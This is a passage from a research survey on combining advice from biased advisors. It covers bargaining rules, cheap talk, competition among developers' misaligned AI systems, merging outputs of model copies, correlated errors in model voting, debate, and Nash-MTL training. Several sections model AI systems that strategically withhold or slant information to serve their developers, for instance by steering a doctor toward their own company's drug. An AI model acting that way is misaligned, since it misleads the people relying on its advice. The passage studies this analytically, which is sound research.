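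Restricting what advisors can say doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, study how to divide items, or chances of getting them, among people who each receive one item in total. Even if people can say only that an item is worth 1 or 0 to them, some can gain under the Nash bargaining rule by lying. The Hylland–Zeckhauser rule gives everyone an equal budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting items. In the same setting, nobody can gain under this rule by lying alone, and no group can lie together in a way that benefits all its members.

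The Nash rule is therefore most reliable when the decision maker can work out the payoffs without asking the advisors, for example from a department's accounts or an advisor's past choices.

### Copies of an advisor

An interest group can also gain influence by supplying more advisors. Suppose two copies of C join the panel, so that the ideal points are 20, 60, 90, 90 and 90. In the table, every advisor has equal weight.

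| Rule | Three advisors | With two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| Average, honest reports | 56.7 | 70 |
| Average, after exaggeration | 60 | 60 |
| Median | 60 | 90 |
| Nash, disagreement payoffs of 0 | 60 | 76.2 |
| Nash, fallback action of 0 | 26.7 | 32 |
| Equal gains, disagreement payoffs of 0 | 55 | 55 |

The median, which resists exaggeration best, changes most because C and its copies make up a majority. The average moves less. After exaggeration it doesn't move at all, because C and its copies can report at most 100 each, and three reports of 100 out of five already give 60. A third copy would raise the average to 66.7.

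The Nash outcome rises because the product now includes C's gain three times. With disagreement payoffs of 0, enough copies would bring it close to 90. With a fallback action of 0, it could never pass 40, because A would refuse anything higher. Copies don't affect the version of the equal-gains rule that maximizes the smallest gain, because a copy's gain is never smaller than the original's.

A decision maker who knows about the copies can make them share one advisor's weight. Renault and Trannoy's axiom of distribution invariance requires the outcome to depend only on how much weight stands behind each ideal point. In their example, a US senator's weight matches the number of people they represent, and the outcome should be the same if those people all agreed with the senator and voted directly. The weighted average and the weighted median both satisfy this axiom. With C's weight split three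 ways, the honest average returns to 56.7 and the median to 60. The Nash outcome with disagreement payoffs of 0 also returns to 60 if C and its copies share one bargaining weight.

A copy is hard to recognise. As with the two doctors' similar opinions about a dose, the decision maker can't tell from the proposals whether the advisors reached them separately, and so needs to know who employs the advisors and what information they used.

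### Experts who know more than the decision maker

Advisors can also tailor what they say about facts that they know and the decision maker doesn't. Economists call these messages cheap talk when sending them doesn't in itself make the advisor worse off and the decision maker can't check them.

Krishna and Morgan studied two experts who know the same facts. They found that a second expert can help when the two have opposed biases, and so different reasons to mislead, but not when their biases point the same way.

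Decisions with more than one part can make honesty easier. McGee and Yang (2011), in *Cheap Talk with Two Senders and Complementary Information*, report Marco Battaglini's 2002 result that two experts can generally reveal everything in this case. Suppose one expert wants too much money for schools but has no bias about roads, while the other wants too much for roads but has no bias about schools. If both know all the facts, and each cares about the two budgets separately, the decision maker can ask each expert only about the budget on which that expert is unbiased.

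McGee and Yang study experts who each know a different part of the facts. In their example, a chief executive chooses the size of a factory. The marketing manager knows demand, the production manager knows how efficient production would be, and the best size is the product of the two. If both managers always want a factory that is larger than the best size by some fixed amount, more honesty from one encourages more honesty from the other. An exaggerated demand figure increases the factory's size most when production is efficient, because the executive multiplies it by a larger number. The more the production manager reveals, the more the effect of the exaggeration varies, and the more the marketing manager risks getting a factory that is too large even for marketing.

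In this model, how much the managers reveal depends on the size of their biases, not their direction. The direction matters if the executive can let one manager hear from the other and then decide. If both biases point the same way and the managers would tell the executive anything useful, the executive does better to let the less biased one decide. If the biases are opposed and both are large enough, the executive should keep the decision.

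### Choosing one of two binding proposals

Sometimes the decision maker has to adopt one expert's proposal unchanged. In *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb consider two experts with known biases, each of whom has an imperfect estimate of the best action. If both experts are biased upward, the decision maker should choose the lower proposal.

The experts exaggerate by more than their biases, although one might expect competition to make them more moderate. An expert whose proposal wins learns that the other's estimate was higher, which suggests that their own was too low, so they add something to their proposal in advance to allow for this. Bidders in an auction make a similar adjustment because the winner is often the one who overestimated the prize.

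Suppose two experts each have a bias of 10 and an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20, and everyone's loss is the squared distance from their ideal action. Each expert then adds about 21.3 to its estimate. Choosing the lower proposal offsets the extra exaggeration, so the chosen proposal is 10 too high on average, the same as a single expert's. But its standard deviation is 16.5 instead of 20, so the decision maker's average loss falls from 500 to about 373.

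A second expert with the same bias is useful here, unlike in Krishna and Morgan's model, because that expert has new information. Ambrus and colleagues find that adding a biased expert can be worthwhile even when the first is unbiased. They also find that two experts with the same bias are better than two with equal and opposite biases. When the biases are opposite, the decision maker nearly always chooses the same expert and makes little use of what the other knows.

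If the experts' biases are large and opposed, the decision maker can gain by committing to occasionally choose the proposal that looks worse. This makes heavy exaggeration risky for the expert with the high bias. When the biases are the same, a small reward for being chosen also helps, but a large one can push the proposals too far the other way.

Rivalry is much more powerful if the decision maker can recognise a better proposal. Suppose the decision maker adopts whichever proposal is closest to their best point of 40, and all the advisors know this point. If B proposes 60, A can win with 21. B can then win with 58, which A can beat with 23, and so on until the outcome is 40. If A's ideal point were 50, no advisor would want to go below 50, and the outcome would be 50. Opposed biases therefore cancel out, but if all the advisors are biased in the same direction, the decision maker gets the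 proposal of the least biased one.

### Searching through several agents' proposals

Computer scientists have studied a related problem, delegated search, in which the decision maker relies on agents to find good options. For example, a funding agency may ask several research groups for proposals. Each agent finds some options at random and submits one. The decision maker can verify how good a submitted proposal is but can't see the options the agents kept back. An agent gains only if its proposal wins.

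By announcing a minimum standard, a decision maker with one agent can guarantee at least half of what they would expect if they could see every option. They can't always guarantee more. Suppose the agent has one option that is certain to be worth 1 to the decision maker, and another that is worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A decision maker who saw both would expect 1.99. If the agent prefers the safe option, a low standard gives the decision maker 1. A high standard excludes the safe option and leaves a 1% chance of 100, which is also worth 1 on average.

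Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, show that if the agents know each other's options, competition guarantees the decision maker at least the value of the second-best agent's best option. The decision maker only has to take the best proposal, and doesn't need to know the odds. Suppose one agent has options worth 90 and 65 to the decision maker and prefers the one worth 65. It can safely propose the 65 if its rival's best option is worth 60, but has to propose the 90 if the rival's best is worth 80.

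The second-best agent limits how strong the guarantee can be. When one agent has all the good options, adding others doesn't improve on the guarantee of one half. The results are better when the agents are symmetric, with the same number of options drawn from the same distribution. If values range from 0 to 100, the expected loss compared with seeing every option is at most 50 points with two agents, and this bound falls towards 37 as more join. The bound is much lower in favourable cases, such as about 9 points for three agents who each have ten options with values spread evenly over the range.

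Bechtel and Dughmi (2024), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, prove that with many symmetric agents, a minimum standard gets the decision maker almost as much as they would get by seeing all the options. With *k* agents, the fraction they lose is at most a constant multiple of (ln *k*)/*k*. No rule can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than 1/*k*.

More agents give more options to the decision maker, who can then set a high standard and still expect someone to meet it. This explains the guarantee more than competition does, because Bechtel and Dughmi get the same guarantee even for agents who try to make the decision maker's result as bad as possible while keeping some chance of winning.

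These guarantees require the agents not to collude, and most also require symmetry. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct cases where the agents know only the odds of each other's options, and either the agents differ or their interests are correlated with the decision maker's. In some equilibria, every agent proposes the option worst for the decision maker, and choosing the best proposal gives no protection.

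## AI systems with different objectives: competition, merging and voting

Someone who wants advice from AI can consult systems from several companies or run many copies of one system. Systems from different companies may have different objectives, because the companies have their own interests or because training didn't produce quite the objective they intended. Copies of one system start out the same, but a designer can give them different instructions, and they may answer the same question differently.

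### Competition between developers

An AI system is aligned with a decision maker if it pursues the decision maker's objective. Collina and colleagues ask whether several misaligned systems can be as useful as one aligned system. In their model, each developer first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its system will respond to anything a person might write. This resembles training a model and releasing it unchanged. The decision maker learns the rules, questions the systems and chooses an action. The best action depends on facts, such as a patient's condition, that the systems have more information about than the decision maker does. Each developer's payoff depends on the action and the facts, and the results concern equilibria among the developers.

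The main assumption is that the decision maker's payoff function lies close to the convex hull of the developers' payoff functions. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the decision maker's payoff from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be developer *i*'s. There must be non-negative weights that sum to one, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

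The number ε is the largest mismatch. The constant *c* allows for developers who rate every outcome too high or too low by the same amount, which doesn't change their preferences.

Suppose the right budget share is *y*, which only the systems know. System A's developer always wants 20 points less than *y*, system B's always wants 20 points more, and everyone's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. If the outcome is *x*, the average of the two developers' losses is

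½(*x* − *y* + 20)² + ½(*x* − *y* − 20)² = (*x* − *y*)² + 400,

which is the decision maker's loss plus a constant. So ε is 0, although neither system is aligned. If everyone instead loses one point per unit of distance, the smallest possible ε is 10 on the 100-point scale. Adding a system C whose developer wants 50 points more than *y* doesn't reduce it.

The weights only have to exist. Nobody needs to know them, whereas a decision maker who averages proposals has to choose the weights.

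### Three guarantees

In the first result, the decision maker questions all the systems. If the decision maker could have learned the best action from an aligned system, then in every equilibrium they get at least what they would have got with that system, minus 2ε.

The second result requires only that they could learn roughly how good each action is, but they must commit to reporting their honest estimates in every round of conversation and to choosing an action at random at the end, with better actions more likely. Their own information must also become less useful once they have the systems' information, as when they and the systems have taken noisy readings of the same quantity. The guarantee is very loose in practice. With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the proof requires about 300 trillion rounds of conversation to bring the error in the estimates below 0.1 with 90% probability.

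In the third and most practical result, the decision maker tests all the systems and then uses only the best one, as a hospital might sign a contract with one supplier. In every equilibrium, they do at most 2ε worse than they would have with an aligned system, whatever the facts are like and however much that system could have taught them.

1. Suppose that in some equilibrium the decision maker gets less than this.
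2. Any developer could switch to the rule that an aligned system would use. The decision maker would then choose that developer's system and get everything an aligned system can give.
3. Since this is an equilibrium, no developer gains from the switch. Each developer likes the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one, so every weighted average of their payoffs is at least as high under the current outcome.
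4. But one of those averages, apart from a constant, is within ε of the decision maker's own payoff. The current outcome can therefore be at most 2ε worse for the decision maker than the aligned one, which contradicts the first step.

The second step depends on the decision maker recognising when a system offers better service. Likewise, in the earlier contest between binding proposals, competition moved the outcome to 40 only because the decision maker could tell which proposal was closest.

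### Why the developers must take each other into account

The hull condition isn't enough if each developer ignores the others. Collina and colleagues show this with the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, both of whom know whether the defendant is guilty.

| Verdict and facts | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict, guilty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict, innocent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
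| Acquit, guilty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit, innocent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's payoff is always the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so the hull condition holds exactly. The weights sum to two, but the first and third results don't depend on that total. Two thirds of defendants are guilty.

Suppose each lawyer picks the rule that would be best for them if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows nothing more will convict everyone. The defence lawyer says "innocent" about every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A defendant called innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge, who acquits when indifferent, lets them go. The judge does no better with both lawyers than with the defence lawyer alone. Her average payoff is 1.67, compared with 2 if she knew the truth.

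These rules are not an equilibrium once the lawyers know about each other. The prosecutor gets 0.67 on average because half of the guilty go free, but could get 1.33 by revealing everything. A person who collects advice from systems whose developers never considered rival systems may therefore miss the benefits of competition, even if the systems' biases are perfectly balanced.

### Objectives and proposals have different hulls

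The guarantees concern the hull of the developers' objectives, not the hull of their proposals.

Suppose a doctor can prescribe a patient drug 1, drug 2 or physiotherapy, and gets advice from two companies' AI systems. The doctor's payoff is the average of the companies' payoffs.

| Treatment | Company 1 | Company 2 | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Drug 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Physiotherapy | 6 | 6 | 6 |

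Each system proposes its own company's drug. A vote or a lottery between the two proposals can't produce physiotherapy, because neither system proposed it. Competition can lead the doctor to prescribe it. If the doctor is about to prescribe drug 1, company 2 gets nothing. It would get 6 from physiotherapy, so it would rather have its system tell the doctor that physiotherapy is best. Company 1 is in the same position if the doctor is about to prescribe drug 2.

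The budget example with straight-line payoffs is the reverse case, because 40 is inside only the hull of the proposals. With ε at 10, the guarantee is 80 points out of 100, which the decision maker could also get by adopting A's or B's proposal unchanged.

### Testing the hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of many imperfect systems can match a person's judgments better than any one of them. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, they represented the person's judgments with ratings from a language model told to answer as an ordinary person using common sense. They then had another model reword the instructions in 100 ways and collected ratings under each version. For films, they used the average ratings of real viewers and again compared them with ratings under 100 versions of a prompt.

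With all 100 versions available, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version for the ethical scenarios and 71% lower for the films. Most of the weights were zero. When the researchers didn't require the weights to sum to one, the best mixture used about 18 versions for the ethical scenarios and 26 for the films. The plain average did much worse than the weighted one, and for the films it was worse than the best single version.

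They also used survey data to compare individual Americans' opinions with those of nine language models. On all four groups of questions they report, the best mixture of the models with non-negative weights was closer to people's answers than the best single model.

These tests only partly support the assumption. The condition limits the largest mismatch over all actions and facts, but the experiments measured the average squared error, which can be small even if a few mismatches are large. In the ethical test, the same model produced both the "human" ratings and the ratings to be mixed, so the test could not detect any bias in that model relative to real people. The film test is stronger because its target came from people.

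The last experiment simulated the contest in which the decision maker picks one system. The researchers wrote down payoffs for up to six advisors and searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the decision maker. Even in that equilibrium, the decision maker always got at least what the theory guarantees, and sometimes exactly that. Going from one advisor to two usually helped the decision maker a lot. But the simulation represented advisors as rows in a table of payoffs and computed their best replies exactly. Real developers may not find their best replies, since such equilibria are hard to compute.

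The assumption that developers commit to their rules also matters a lot. In Sobel and Crawford's model, an advisor with a fixed upward bias and squared-distance losses hides part of what it knows. If it could commit to a rule beforehand, it would reveal everything. The decision maker always picks the average of the values the message leaves possible, so vague messages can't raise its choice on average and only make that choice less accurate. Collina and colleagues think commitment is a reasonable assumption for today's models, whose settings are fixed before release, but may become less reasonable as AI agents start to change over time.

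### Merging the outputs of copies

Copies of one model don't have rival developers, so a designer who uses several must benefit in some other way. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call an output elicitable if some instruction would make a single copy produce it. In their model, an output is a list of amounts, such as how much of a reading list covers each topic. The designer can't ask for these amounts directly. An instruction can only reward broader features and limit the total, and the copy then produces the highest-scoring output it can. Merging is useful when it turns elicitable outputs into one that isn't elicitable. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan find three mechanisms that can make this happen.

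The first is support expansion, where the merged output covers something a copy's output left out. Suppose a designer wants a reading list that is half complexity theory and half macroeconomics, but can ask only for "computer science theory" and "economics". Papers on mechanism design, which lies between the two fields, count 0.6 towards each. The list the designer wants scores 0.5 on each feature, while a list of only mechanism design papers scores 0.6 on each. A copy will therefore choose the mechanism design list over the designer's under any instruction that rewards these features. The designer can instead ask one copy for computer science theory and another for economics, and combine the lists.

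In feasibility expansion, merging produces an output that no single copy could. Suppose a copy can't write useful material without adding at least as much padding, and padding comes in two kinds. One copy writes one unit of useful material and one unit of the first kind of padding, and another writes the same useful material with one unit of the second kind. Keeping only what the two outputs share leaves the useful material without any padding.

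Binding set contraction works when a copy could produce the desired output but no instruction makes it do so. Suppose a copy can write no more padding than useful material. Each kind of padding counts fully towards one feature, and useful material counts only 0.2 towards each. One unit of useful material scores 0.2 on both features, but half a unit with a quarter of a unit of each kind of padding scores 0.35 on both, so a copy will never write useful material alone. If the designer rewards one feature per copy, each copy writes as much of its own kind of padding as it can. The two outputs again have only the useful material in common, so the merged output contains no padding and is below the limit that each copy reached.

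A merging operation that uses none of these mechanisms adds nothing. An output is elicitable for given features exactly when no small change within the copy's limits would keep every feature at least as high while using less of the total. If the merged output covers nothing that a particular copy's output lacks, and reaches every limit that the copy's output reaches, then any small change possible from the merged output is also possible from the copy's. None of those changes is an improvement, because the copy's output is elicitable, so the merged output is elicitable too.

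Of the three mechanisms, only feasibility expansion guarantees a gain. The theorem also implies that designers who keep only what several answers have in common can't use support expansion, and that the other two mechanisms work only if the model is limited in what it can produce. If a model has no such limits, intersecting its answers adds nothing, although combining lists may still help.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tried all three mechanisms on reading lists written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They searched through the prompts allowed in each test for the one whose output came closest to the merged list. The table gives the share of papers on each topic, and a paper can count towards more than one.

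| Mechanism | Merged list | Closest list from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Support expansion | 43% complexity theory, 47% macroeconomics | 74% complexity theory, 0% macroeconomics |
| Feasibility expansion | 67% blockchain, 22% distributed systems | 67% blockchain, 39% distributed systems |
| Binding set contraction | 87% deep learning, 0% older language methods | 83% deep learning, 11% older language methods |

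The first difference is large, but it came from the vague prompts. When a single prompt named complexity theory and macroeconomics, the list contained 52% and 51%, and merging was no longer necessary. Vague prompts can't explain the second difference, because its prompts already named the exact topics. Another copy of the model sorted the papers by title, so the results don't show whether the papers were real or worth reading.

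### Voting when models make the same mistakes

Taking the intersection of several copies' answers removes an error that only one copy makes but keeps an error that they all make. Majority voting has the same weakness.

Suppose 80% of questions are ordinary and the rest are tricky. Each model independently has a 90% chance of getting an ordinary question right and a 20% chance of getting a tricky one right, so a single model is right 76% of the time. The majority vote of a huge panel would be right on every ordinary question and wrong on every tricky one, so it would be right 80% of the time, and adding more models could not improve on that. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general result that, as the panel grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that something the voters have in common pushes each one's probability of being right below one half.

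A related formula converts *n* voters with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ),

where γ is the correlation between any two voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes. Telling the copies to use different strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, did not solve the problem.

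Models from different companies also share many errors. Kim and colleagues studied a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel may therefore make its members' errors more alike.

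A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when the models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

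A decision maker could try to find the best model and rely on it alone, but that requires a trustworthy way to mark the models' answers. Using another language model to mark them reintroduces the shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The decision maker in the third result on competition faces the same difficulty when testing the systems.

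### Making a panel more varied

One remedy is to give each family of related models a single vote, just as copies of an advisor can share one weight. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines this for models that handle both images and text. Voting by family helps when some families are much larger than others, when errors are more alike within families than between them, and when each family is right more often than wrong. It doesn't help if all families are the same size.

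But knowing who made a model gives only a rough idea of its errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use the text that models write to measure how much the models differ. They compress two models' answers together and measure how much space this saves, since texts that share patterns compress better together. They then remove the part of the result that depends only on how often each character occurs.

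Tieman and Markou applied this to 38 models' answers to open-ended questions and compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance would produce, the most similar pairs of models scored 0.167. The most different pairs scored 0.086, so even they shared more errors than chance would predict. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors, since the most similar pairs by that measure scored 0.141 and the most different 0.139. Tieman and Markou looked only at pairs and left open whether a panel chosen in this way would vote better.

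A decision maker can also change the number of votes needed for approval. When a panel of models checks computer code, approving a dangerous change may do far more harm than rejecting a good one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that correlated errors can change which threshold has the lowest expected loss. A statistical model fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks predicted the losses on new items and could be used to choose a threshold for them. This method needs past cases with known answers, as does choosing weights for an average.

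### Debate against a plain vote

Goeree and Yariv found that people often make better group decisions when they talk first. In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, sometimes repeatedly, before a final vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether debate improves on voting alone. They tried several forms of debate, using five copies of one model and seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy.

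| Method | Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Nearly all of Qwen's difference between debate and voting came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the best form of debate only 76%. On the other six sets of questions, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Llama's vote was still about two points ahead of debate when arithmetic was left out. So for these models, debate was roughly as good as a plain vote or worse, and it takes more computing. Longer debates usually didn't help. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave similar results on two sets of questions.

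Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief is like an urn of balls. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five agents starts with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball, so its first answer has a 60% chance of being right. After each round, it adds one ball for each of the five answers given. On average it adds three right balls and two wrong ones, which leaves the expected share of right balls at 60%.

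A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Here, the agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if the agents it listens to are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This is true of identical copies that all read each other's answers. Debate will sometimes move a copy toward the right answer and sometimes away from it, but on average it doesn't make the copy more likely to be right.

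In the urn example, debate makes the final vote slightly less accurate. If the five agents vote without debating, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time, because all five have seen the same answers and an unlucky first round misleads them all.

The argument assumes that agents update by counting answers and ignoring the reasons for them. If agents can recognise a good argument, right answers will spread more easily than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues imitated this by letting an agent keep its answer once it was right, which raised Qwen's accuracy to about 83%. But this requires knowing the right answers in advance. They also tried more realistic rules that encouraged agents to keep or adopt the majority's answer. These improved on ordinary debate but reached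 only about 76%, no better than voting without debate.

Copies of one model that all read the same question also have little information to exchange, unlike the people in Goeree and Yariv's experiment, who each had private information. Debate may be more useful for agents that have read different documents or have different skills. When Choi and colleagues gave agents different roles for medical questions, such as doctor and psychologist, the best form of debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. The same approach did not help on school mathematics, where debate scored at most 89% and the vote 93.7%.

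### A bias that every system shares

Collina and colleagues expect the hull condition to hold partly because developers aim for the right objective and miss in different directions. Suppose each system's payoffs equal the decision maker's plus random errors that average zero and are independent across systems. With enough systems, the plain average of their payoffs then comes close to the decision maker's. With ten actions, ten possible sets of facts and payoffs between 0 and 1, 415 systems are enough to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95% probability, according to the paper's formula.

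Shared errors weaken this argument, because adding more systems doesn't remove them. Suppose every system overrates one action by 0.2 on average. Choosing *c* to split the mismatch evenly between that action and the others halves it, so ε for the plain average approaches 0.1 as systems are added, and the guarantee is 0.2 below what an aligned system would provide. The tests on language models mostly measured factual mistakes, so they don't directly show that the systems' objectives share a bias, but they give reason to doubt that different developers' errors are independent.

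A shared bias does harm when it favours some actions over others, but not when it is the same for every action. In one simulation, Collina and colleagues used film ratings from fans of six genres to represent the advisors' payoffs. The fans rated almost every film higher than the average viewer did. If the difference were the same for every film, the constant *c* would absorb it completely.

Even then, the hull condition can hold if some of the systems lean the other way overall. In the example with squared distances, A's developer wanted 20 less than the right number, and B's wanted 20 more. If both now want 10 more than before, their biases become −10 and +30. Weights of ¾ and ¼ balance them, and ε is still 0. If both instead want 30 more than before, their biases become +10 and +50, and no weights can balance them.

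For example, suppose the judge hears only prosecutors, who all prefer a conviction whatever the facts. No weights bring ε below 0.5, so the theorem guarantees her a payoff of only 1, the lowest in the table. In one equilibrium, no prosecutor reveals anything and she convicts everyone. Adding ten more prosecutors would not change this, but adding one defence lawyer would, because the weights don't have to match the numbers on each side. The defence lawyer gets nothing when the judge convicts everyone, and would therefore rather tell her the truth.

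## Bargaining rules applied to AI systems

The most developed use of the Nash bargaining rule in AI is in training one model to do several tasks. The vision system of a self-driving car, for example, has to detect lanes, other objects and free space at once. A change that makes the model better at one task may make it worse at another. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) propose a method called Nash-MTL, which treats each step of training as a bargaining problem with the tasks as the advisors.

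### How Nash-MTL weights the tasks

Training changes a model's parameters (its internal numbers) in many small steps. Let *g*ᵢ be the negative gradient of the error on task *i*. It points in the direction that improves the task fastest, and its length is the rate of improvement in that direction. A small step Δ improves task *i* by about *g*ᵢ · Δ. For a step of a given length, this product is largest when the step points the same way as *g*ᵢ, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they are more than 90° apart.

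Disagreement means leaving the parameters as they are, so every disagreement payoff is 0 and each task's gain is *g*ᵢ · Δ. Among steps up to some maximum length, the Nash rule chooses the one that maximises

log(*g*₁ · Δ) + … + log(*g*ₖ · Δ).

The weights follow from this.

1. If a step helps every task, a longer step in the same direction helps them all more. The best step therefore has the maximum length.
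2. The sum of the logarithms rises fastest in the direction *g*₁/(*g*₁ · Δ) + … + *g*ₖ/(*g*ₖ · Δ). At the best step, this must be the direction of Δ itself, because otherwise turning Δ towards it would raise the sum.
3. Apart from its length, Δ is therefore a weighted sum α₁*g*₁ + … + αₖ*g*ₖ, in which each task's weight αᵢ is 1 divided by its gain.
4. Putting this sum in place of Δ gives a condition that the weights must satisfy for every task *i*:

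αᵢ × (α₁ *g*ᵢ · *g*₁ + … + αₖ *g*ᵢ · *g*ₖ) = 1.

As in the budget example, the task that gains least gets the most weight. A task's weight rises if the other tasks conflict with it and falls if they help it.

Suppose one task has a gradient of length 10, another has a gradient of length 1, and the gradients point 120° apart. The conditions are 100α₁² − 5α₁α₂ = 1 and α₂² − 5α₁α₂ = 1, so α₂ is ten times α₁ and the step points exactly halfway between the two gradients. The table compares steps of length 1.

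| Step | Improvement in task 1 | Improvement in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the gradients | 9.96 | −0.42 |
| Nash-MTL | 5.00 | 0.50 |

The second task has almost no effect on the plain average, and the resulting step makes performance on that task worse. Nash-MTL gives each task half the improvement it would get from a step chosen for that task alone.

In this case the difference comes entirely from the lengths of the gradients. If both had length 1, the plain average would point in the same direction as Nash-MTL. With more than two tasks, the methods can differ even when the gradients have equal lengths. Suppose three tasks have gradients of length 1, two of them almost identical and the third at right angles to both. The plain average improves the first two tasks by 0.89 each and the third by 0.45, while Nash-MTL improves the first two by 0.82 each and the third by 0.58.

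Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on QM9, a set of chemistry tasks, and measured how much worse one shared model did than separate models for each task. The shared model did 178% worse when trained on the plain sum of the tasks' errors and 62% worse when trained with Nash-MTL. With a simpler method that also ignores the scale of each task, it did 78% worse, so most of the improvement came from ignoring scale and a smaller part from bargaining.

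The method is slow if it needs every task's gradient at every step. Updating the weights only once every few steps made training up to about ten times faster on QM9, but the results were noticeably worse in some cases.

The rule's protection is also limited because it does not compensate tasks that have gained little so far. The fallback is always the current model, so the disagreement payoffs reset to zero after each step. Training stops when no small step would help every task, the same gridlock that kept the budget at 50. The stopping point depends on where training began.

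### What later work found

Several researchers have changed the bargaining weights or the disagreement point. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, use unequal weights when some tasks serve only to help the model learn others, and report that this consistently beat competing methods. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) replaces "no update" as the disagreement point. It gives each objective its own block of parameters, finds an approximate equilibrium between the objectives, and starts bargaining from there. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies bargaining to merging the specialised parts of a single model.

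The original method also has a technical weakness, because its condition on the weights fixes the length of the weighted sum of gradients at the square root of the number of tasks, so the steps do not get smaller as the gradients shrink. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) rescales the weights to sum to one and reports that this made training much steadier.

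The evidence from language models is less favourable. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) trained models to answer mathematics questions accurately, concisely and clearly. It compared nine ways of combining these three objectives, including Nash-MTL and a plain weighted sum. On two small Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points from its peak under every method except one, which had failed to learn at all. On one of these models, final accuracy was 54% after training for accuracy alone and 36% after training with the plain weighted sum.

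On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, the plain sum again lost accuracy, by 20 points, while Nash-MTL and every other method that learned anything improved all three objectives. This result supports adjusting the weights during training but doesn't favour bargaining in particular. Nash-MTL can fail, as it did on Qwen2.5, even though it chooses only steps that should help every task. That benefit is expected only for one small step with exact gradients, and Lu and Jiang point out that what happens at a single step doesn't determine where training ends up.

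According to *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025), the plain sum or a fixed weighted average is still the most popular method in practice, although it can't always reach every efficient outcome.

### Writing a joint statement

A bargaining rule can also combine opinions into a text. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) treats writing as a series of choices between tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each party has a language model prompted with that party's opinion. The party's payoff from a statement is the probability its model assigns to that statement, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens.

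In their example, one party wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power.

| Statement | Solar party | Nuclear party |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first statement is best for both parties, so the choice is easy. If nobody had thought of it, "go nuclear" would have the highest sum of payoffs, at 0.80. Blair and Larson instead choose the lottery over statements that has the largest product of average payoffs, which economists call Nash welfare. This lottery picks the solar statement with a probability of about 31% and the nuclear one with about 69%, for average payoffs of 0.29 and 0.46.

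The system can then write the text one token at a time. It picks each token with the probability that a statement drawn from the lottery would continue that way, given that the statement starts with the text so far.

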